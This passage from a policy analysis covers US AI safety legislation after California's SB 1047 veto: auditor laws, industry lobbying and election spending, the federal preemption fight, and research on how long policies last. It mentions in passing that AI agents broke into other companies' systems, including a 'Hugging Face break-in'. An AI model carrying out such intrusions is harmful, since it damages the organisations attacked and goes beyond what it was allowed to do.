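| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to have an audit |
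| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None | None |
| Liability | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | An audit can help limit a company's liability |

The table omits two of SB 1047's duties because no later law includes them. One is the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The other is the requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers. This requirement drew much less attention than the ban, but it would have given the state a way to learn about large training runs by companies it had never heard of.

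### California after the Hugging Face break-in

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which both concern AI auditors, on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California from January 2029 without registering with the state. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires developers to get an audit. It also says that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited.

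Compulsory audits would be worth little without these rules, modest as they look beside a ban or a shutdown duty. At a California Senate hearing in October, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026 and left a state agency to write rules for the auditors. There probably would not have been enough qualified firms by then.

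Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, more than a year before agents started breaking into other companies' systems, so Newsom had finished bills to sign when he wanted to respond. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add a California set of standards to the national and international ones still in development.

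Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to put the two laws into practice faster and asked a new group of experts what else the state should do. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the idea of an emergency shutoff came from the bill he had vetoed. In the order, Newsom also asked whether companies should have to report a wider range of incidents. SB 53 has a gap here because its clause on loss of control covers only events that cause death or injury, and an attack on a company's computers usually causes neither. SB 1047 would have covered a model's unrequested behaviour if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so the Hugging Face break-in might well have qualified.

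The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut a model down, but would not have given officials a general power to order a shutdown.

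CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several smaller proposals that would restore parts of SB 1047. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The experts also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which SB 1047 did not propose.

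Newsom changed his position within two years, without voters having to replace him. The break-ins are the obvious reason, and his press release mentions dozens of recent incidents. But he is also widely expected to run for president, and an AI safety policy that looked like a risk to the state's largest industry in 2024 had become a way to criticise an opponent. Part of the release contrasts California with Donald Trump's Washington.

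None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to enact the recommendations, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. An ordinary California bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028, three years after SB 1047 would have done.

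### What the defeat cost

The veto delayed regulation. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, but SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so published safety plans and whistleblower protection came a year later. Two other requirements will come two years late: reporting within 72 hours, in New York and Illinois, and audits, in Illinois alone. A year matters more in AI than in most industries. The first models trained with more than 10^26 operations came out during 2025, when no American state had a law written for such models in force.

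Where a law comes from may matter less than these dates suggest. A large developer can hardly withdraw from Illinois, and auditing a model for customers in one state but not another would be awkward. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their laws "essentially a national framework", though Congress could still override them.

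That spread is the main evidence for a more optimistic interpretation of the veto, in which defeat forced Wiener to write a narrower bill that could pass and be copied by other states. The events fit this interpretation. The veto led to the expert group, whose report made it politically easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, and New York and Illinois then borrowed from that law. Wiener had also learned from SB 1047 which clauses companies would fight hardest.

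But the spread of the narrower law is not evidence that a stronger one would have failed to spread, because nobody knows what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047. Other states might have copied it. New York's legislators were willing to pass a ban on risky releases nine months after the veto, and they might have found it easier to keep the ban if California already had one. Courts or Congress might equally have struck SB 1047 down and left other states more cautious.

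Leicht's prediction that the bill's opponents would be more effective the next time has so far been wrong about narrow laws, since three states passed them and some former opponents helped. He also doubted that the fight had improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028, and he may still be right about that. No state has restored penalties that grow with the cost of a model or barred a company from releasing one. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' cyberattacks, so the courts may decide that older laws already make developers liable for some of the harm such attacks cause, which would make the loss of SB 1047's liability clause matter less.

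The timing was quite good for people who came to AI policy after the veto. Someone who started in October 2024 had five months before the experts' draft appeared and nine before Wiener added the main duties to SB 53. Illinois was still writing its audit rules in 2026. Fathom, a non-profit that launched only in 2024, sponsored SB 813, which was before the legislature by February 2025. The bill took another 19 months to become law, against the opposition of several technology trade associations, and its central scheme is voluntary.

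## How industry opposition organised, and the fight over state laws

Technology companies employed lobbyists in Washington and the state capitals long before ChatGPT. When AI became a political subject in 2023, they could start work at once, while most safety groups still had to hire people and get meetings. If the industry also became better organised each year, a group that started late would lose ground even when no policy window had closed. Companies' spending grew quickly, but between July 2025 and the end of 2026 they repeatedly failed to get Congress to pass a law stopping states from writing their own AI rules, the measure many of them wanted most.

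### How companies turn attention into influence

When attention to AI rises suddenly, officials have to make decisions about a technology they barely know, and the companies that build it are the easiest to ask. The 2024 ABC News report *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes how the industry won influence largely by teaching members of Congress about AI from its own point of view. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had made progress. This is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, since Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and its members had introduced so many competing AI bills that the bills might have stalled anyway.

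Companies also try to change what officials think the problem is. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The industry uses such figures to argue that companies face a confusing patchwork of rules, though a worried parent might take them as a sign that the states were doing their job. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

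The industry objected to a patchwork of state laws and had an obvious solution ready, a single national standard. The complaint has some basis. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Differing rules also burden small companies more. But the complaint is a poor argument against the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which closely resemble one another and put most of their duties on a few very large developers.

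Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, use Kingdon's framework to explain why large technology companies are so well placed to do all this. Other scholars had suggested adding a technology stream, for the people who develop new technologies, to Kingdon's problem, policy and politics streams. Khanal and colleagues argue that the largest companies differ from ordinary innovators because they own the infrastructure that others depend on and mainly use their position to serve their own interests. These companies can also influence Kingdon's three streams directly, so they have less work to do to bring the streams together when a policy window opens.

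The study treats ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that sped up this concentration of power, though the release did no obvious harm. The study's main weakness is that it treats "Big Tech" as one actor with one set of interests. That was more plausible in 2023 than in 2026, when executives of rival AI companies were funding opposing sides in the same elections.

Companies with permanent staff can also plan for windows that open on a schedule. John de Figueiredo's *The Timing, Intensity, and Composition of Interest Group Lobbying* used up to 25 years of records of all lobbying expenditure in US states. It found that lobbying rose substantially while legislatures were writing their budgets, and that business groups caused most of the increase. Even groups that budgets hardly affected lobbied harder then, which fits de Figueiredo's theory that they wanted legislators to attach riders, clauses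 that add or remove regulation, to the budget bills. His data are about two decades older than the fight over AI, but the industry's first big chance to block state AI laws came from a rider of this kind.

### How quickly AI lobbying grew

Two watchdog groups have counted AI lobbying of the US government. OpenSecrets counts the organisations whose lobbyists mention AI in their disclosure reports. Its figures appear in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus* and *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate power, counts individual lobbyists, including those who mention data centres or self-driving vehicles. Its results appear in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026).

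| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI issues (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 155 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

The 2022 figure for organisations is an estimate based on OpenSecrets' finding that the number tripled in 2023. The number then rose by 41 per cent in 2024 and 19 per cent in 2025, so about four-fifths of the increase came within roughly two years of ChatGPT's release. A new safety group might take that long just to become able to influence a state bill.

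Some of this speed came from companies relabelling lobbying they already did. A company that already employs a lobbyist can start lobbying on AI by adding a line to a form, and Truthout describes defence contractors doing much the same. Lockheed Martin listed AI in the same line as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. The counts also include groups that want tighter rules. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 and sought stronger copyright protection against AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

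Still, officials mostly hear from business. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counted five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of these pairings in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues.

Spending on AI lobbying is harder to measure than the number of lobbyists. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and nearly $300 million from the start of 2023. Firms don't have to report how much of a client's fee was for AI, so these totals include some work on other subjects. They also exclude what companies spend on in-house lobbyists. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

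In 2026, lobbying spending grew fastest at the AI developers themselves. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million.

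Lobbying spending rose again between July and September, the quarter of the Hugging Face break-in. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the industry was facing criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. It puts the quarter's total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to their accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

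These totals don't show what the companies asked for, and Anthropic and Meta may have spent money on opposite sides of the same rule. According to Infobae, OpenAI discussed safety oversight and legal protection for competitors that share information, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Anthropic's list included child safety, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear.

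Safety and civil rights groups have far less to spend than industry, no matter when they start. Truthout says groups focused on AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less each year. A group that opened a Washington office in 2021 would have had fewer rivals for officials' time, at least for two years. By 2025, it would have been as badly outnumbered as a newcomer, though it would have known more people.

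### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry election network, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the first attempt to block state AI laws. It is built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its model was Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish politicians who favoured strict rules and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in its first five months (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

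A rival network, Public First, followed some months later. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and most of the donor details come from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Main named backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
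| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These results are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its candidates also did not all share its views. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

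Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for a House seat in Manhattan and lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. NDTV Profit, whose figures are slightly higher, reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. The industry's best-known victory is poor evidence that its money decides elections, because the losing side spent nearly twice as much.

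The race may still have frightened other legislators, which is the purpose of the Fairshake model. This is hard to study because nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to introduce. But the network also lost donor support over the attack. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

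Both networks then mostly stayed out of competitive races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis. The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

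Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This presumably refers to the few Republicans they helped in the general election, because Leading the Future's 41 wins mean it can't be true of everyone the PACs supported that year. Democrats won almost everywhere that November, so Graham's defeat shows that AI money could not overcome a national swing, but not that voters punished her for accepting it.

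Public First did not exist when Leading the Future launched, but within about a year it had outspent its rival and helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House. It could move this quickly because its donors were rich. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money goes to elections. A safety group without rich donors could not have achieved Public First's results by starting two years earlier.

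Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation. His claim was roughly true of lobbying but wrong about the 2026 elections. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the two networks disagreed mainly about whether a national AI law should override state laws.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

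Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws. A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than the national ones, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. A ceiling could therefore close the policy window for new safety laws in every state at once.

In May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal AI rules to replace them. The bill was an attractive place for such a clause because budget bills of this type need only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics. Overriding state rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

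The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin understates support for the moratorium, because senators who had backed it, including its champion Ted Cruz, voted to drop it once they knew they had lost. Even so, the industry could not get a majority, despite lobbying hard, finding the right bill and having its party in control of both chambers. Many Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed the clause because they did not want to give up their power to protect residents.

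Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. When they failed to get it into the annual defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme.

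An executive order can't cancel a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has pointed out at every stage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority.

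However, threats can work without legal authority. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Federal pressure probably helped, but Colorado's governor and companies had disliked the original law since it passed, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

The clearest case of federal pressure is Utah, where Republicans control the state government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286 in 2026. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. The bill would also have given whistleblowers the right to sue.

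HB 286 passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Keith says Fiefia withdrew it, which is consistent with the letter having ended its chances.

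HB 286's supporters were not late, since they had a proposal and an influential sponsor before any disaster made the issue urgent. The bill failed, much as SB 1047 did, because a more powerful politician objected. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have had many reasons, but defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, about a year after it failed.

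On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first serious bipartisan proposal in the House, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced national duties to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

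This was a real trade, because the draft's fines and audits went beyond California's law. The draft would also have applied everywhere, whatever happened to the state laws. Someone who cared only about the rules in force in 2027 might reasonably have accepted the trade.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said that the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", so that states could not respond to new harms. A group he leads ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of its six sponsors were Democrats.

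Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for people and companies that use AI. But those three areas are the core of HB 286 and of the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill would still limit what states could require on the subject that most concerns AI safety groups.

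On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would set a floor for state laws instead, leaving more protective ones in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

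Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep its yearly audits, and California could adopt the emergency shutdown power that its experts recommended. But somebody would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state might require reports sooner than the federal law while covering fewer kinds of incident, and a company could argue in court that the state law was weaker overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is not clear how she means to settle such cases.

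In less than 18 months, the leading proposal in Congress went from blocking most state AI laws for ten years to protecting the strictest of them. Companies that wanted a single national standard also missed a policy window, even though they had more money and lobbyists than anyone else. They might have got a better deal by accepting strong federal duties in 2025, when their allies controlled Congress.

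### Whether the White House Accord made the problem seem handled

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but no authority can fine a company for breaking it.

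An accord signed five weeks before an election and two months after the Hugging Face break-in looks well suited to closing the policy window by making people feel they have dealt with the problem. Trump could say he had acted, and companies could tell legislators that audits were already coming and that a law would only add paperwork.

There is little sign that industry opposition swayed the people already trying to regulate AI. In November, California's experts recommended compulsory testing and a shutdown power, and Trahan proposed stronger federal duties. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to stop companies from releasing catastrophically risky models.

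But these people may have been the wrong audience. An AI safety bill needs some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and Republicans could cite the accord as a reason to wait without having to defend the companies. If they do, AI safety bills will lack votes in 2027, and it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the accord or ordinary loyalty to the president.

The accord could also help supporters of regulation. Wiener defended SB 1047 in 2024 by saying that it turned companies' promises into law, and a legislator can now say the same about audits. A company that has promised to hire outside auditors will find it awkward to argue that audits are impossible. The legislator's argument would be especially useful if a signatory publicly broke its promise.

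### What the Democratic majorities can change

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so a federal ceiling can no longer pass without many of their votes. The election's most certain effect on AI law is therefore to protect the state laws from Congress for two years, though the Justice Department can still challenge them in court.

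Passing a new federal law is much harder. Even if every Democratic senator voted for a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition because no bill can pass without 60 votes. He is right about the number of votes, though he has an interest in discouraging supporters of regulation.

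The rules also favour whoever wants to stop a bill. In 2025 they helped safety groups and states, which only had to keep a clause out of a budget bill. In 2027 they will help the companies that oppose new duties. Those companies can also concentrate on weakening a bill, and they won't need a majority in Congress.

A majority doesn't need Republican votes or a president's signature to demand documents from AI companies and question their executives in committee, for instance about safety incidents. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, will be in the House and know in detail how such laws work. Hearings can produce evidence for a later bill, though they can't impose duties on anyone, and a group that begins work now has time to contribute to the hearings.

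Democrats have not agreed on who should lead this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, did not rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. A newcomer would find it hard to know which committee staff to meet first.

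The election may have mattered more in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce state AI laws and can sue companies under older laws, as California's did in November. But many winning candidates had campaigned on data centres or surveillance, and may have no plans for safety rules on advanced models.

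The industry is adjusting as well. Conway has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists, mainly because of a scandal over its chief executive and its sales to China. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028. These efforts need little lead time because the companies can hire people who already know the new committee chairs.

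At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither side expected a comprehensive federal AI law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one to become law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and that companies want a consistent national approach.

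That leaves room for a bargain in which companies accept stricter federal duties if states agree to copy them closely. Federal law would not need to limit how strict state rules could be, since states would have less reason to go further. But the bargain would depend on restraint from fifty legislatures, and some will face strong pressure from voters to go further anyway. Utah is now considering whether to make audits compulsory, which HB 286 did not do, and how to stop companies from choosing friendly auditors.

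## Whether early AI rules become hard to change

People who say that a missed window does lasting damage assume that early decisions are hard to change. So far, some parts of early AI rules have lasted, while others were dropped when they were first seriously challenged. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but members of Congress and state legislators were still writing the same number into bills in 2026. Colorado's legislature passed the country's first broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before companies had to comply with it.

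### How rules become entrenched

Path dependence is the usual explanation for why early decisions are hard to undo. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

His illustration is an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is black, the chance of drawing black rises from a half to two-thirds, and a second black ball raises it to three-quarters. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw can shift the proportions by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the first few draws largely settle it. In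 a process like this, the same event can have a large effect early and almost none late, which is why people worry about late pivots.

Politics works like the urn only if something makes switching harder over time. Pierson takes four candidates from the economist Brian Arthur: set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. All four could apply to an AI law. A company hires compliance staff and builds a testing process, and the staff get better at it. If other states copy the law, the company can use the same process there too. Companies that expect the law to last plan around it, which gives them a reason to want it to last.

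American power companies had a similar experience with limits on mercury from coal plants. Much of the industry fought the limits, which the government adopted in 2011. In 2018, when the Trump administration was reconsidering their legal basis, the industry's trade associations asked it to leave the limits in place because their members had already spent more than $18 billion on complying. The companies may still have thought the rule unwise, but a repeal wouldn't have returned the money and would mainly have helped competitors who hadn't spent it.

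Agencies and beneficiaries can also defend a rule, because an agency's staff have knowledge and jobs that depend on it, and people who receive something from a law will notice if it stops. Pierson points out that drafters often make rules hard to reverse on purpose, because their rivals may win the next election. Politicians who want to change course usually face the harm at once, while the benefits come under a successor. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem".

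A rule can also last because nobody is thinking about it. Legislators believe they have dealt with the subject, which Kingdon gives as one reason policy windows close, and the rule needs no defense because nobody attacks it.

Researchers have applied the idea of path dependence much more broadly since Pierson wrote. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that it had come to cover almost any process in which someone could "find or claim evidence of increasing returns". Pierson notes an exception: a government can sometimes order everybody to switch at the same time, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system, though he thinks this works mainly where switching costs are low. This matters for AI because most companies' spending on AI rules has so far gone on staff and paperwork, which are much easier to redirect than the filters on a power station.

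### Collingridge's dilemma

Technologies as well as rules become entrenched. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that society can't predict a technology's harmful effects early in its life, when changing it would be easy. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much part of the economy that controlling it is "extremely difficult" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, put it more starkly the same year, writing that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes him to explain why it studies the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 rather than later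 ones.

If AI products become harder to control every year, governments should regulate early, even if the first rules are rough. But if the rules also become harder to change, a rough early rule is a more serious mistake. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that detailed mandates for a new technology risk "freezing early assumptions into law". Governments facing both problems can't solve them just by acting early. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, and a computing threshold that officials can update without a new law is a modest example.

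Forty years of experience suggest that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators often act late but then catch up. Governments allowed millions of polluting cars onto the roads before requiring manufacturers to make cars cleaner. By one estimate, yearly American deaths from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

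Those successes depended partly on familiar science, since even a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand. The article finds risks much harder to manage when they come from new mechanisms, or from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of general-purpose AI. It also says that catching up counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage happens in the meantime. Biased hiring software is probably closer to car pollution, since employers, courts and regulators already know what discrimination is and can order a remedy. Losing control of an advanced system could cause sudden or irreversible harm, and regulators would know least about it when they had to act.

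### What happened after close referendums

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, measured how long political decisions last, which neither Pierson nor Collingridge had done. The abstract of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes data on more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900.

He used close votes because popular policies tend to last whether or not they pass at the first attempt. Comparing all winners with all losers would therefore mix up the effect of passing with the effect of being popular. He chose referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, where bad weather or another contest on the ballot might have tipped the result. The narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike in most respects, so later differences between them should be due to the vote. Economists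 call this a regression discontinuity design.

Narrowly passing made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Many losers passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but few did after that. He estimates that half of the initial effect disappears after about 50 years. Groups that evaluate policy campaigns had often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years, which he thinks is too low by more than a factor of ten.

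These figures apply to policies that were already on the ballot, and some of their backers would have tried again after losing. A successful campaign that nobody else would have run has a larger effect, around 60 points, though that estimate needs stronger assumptions. For policies with more than 55 per cent support, the effect is about a quarter smaller in his simulations, because these policies are more likely to pass eventually.

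He explains the persistence differently from Pierson. He found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support. His data best fit the explanation that interest peaks around the vote and then falls, so few people try to repeal the winners or revive the losers. Policies that received more news coverage, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. The size of a policy's effect on the state budget made no difference.

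The results of *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) are closer to Freitas-Groff's than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Gill and colleagues applied the same method to local referendums to preserve open land, using 1,640 held by 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Places that narrowly lost their first vote went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places that narrowly won, and to pass about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Gill and colleagues rightly conclude that defeat is "often reversed", but on their own figures the losers made up only a little over a quarter of the gap left by the first vote. In Freitas-Groff's study, which covered a much longer period, just under 40 per cent of the measures that narrowly lost ended up in force.

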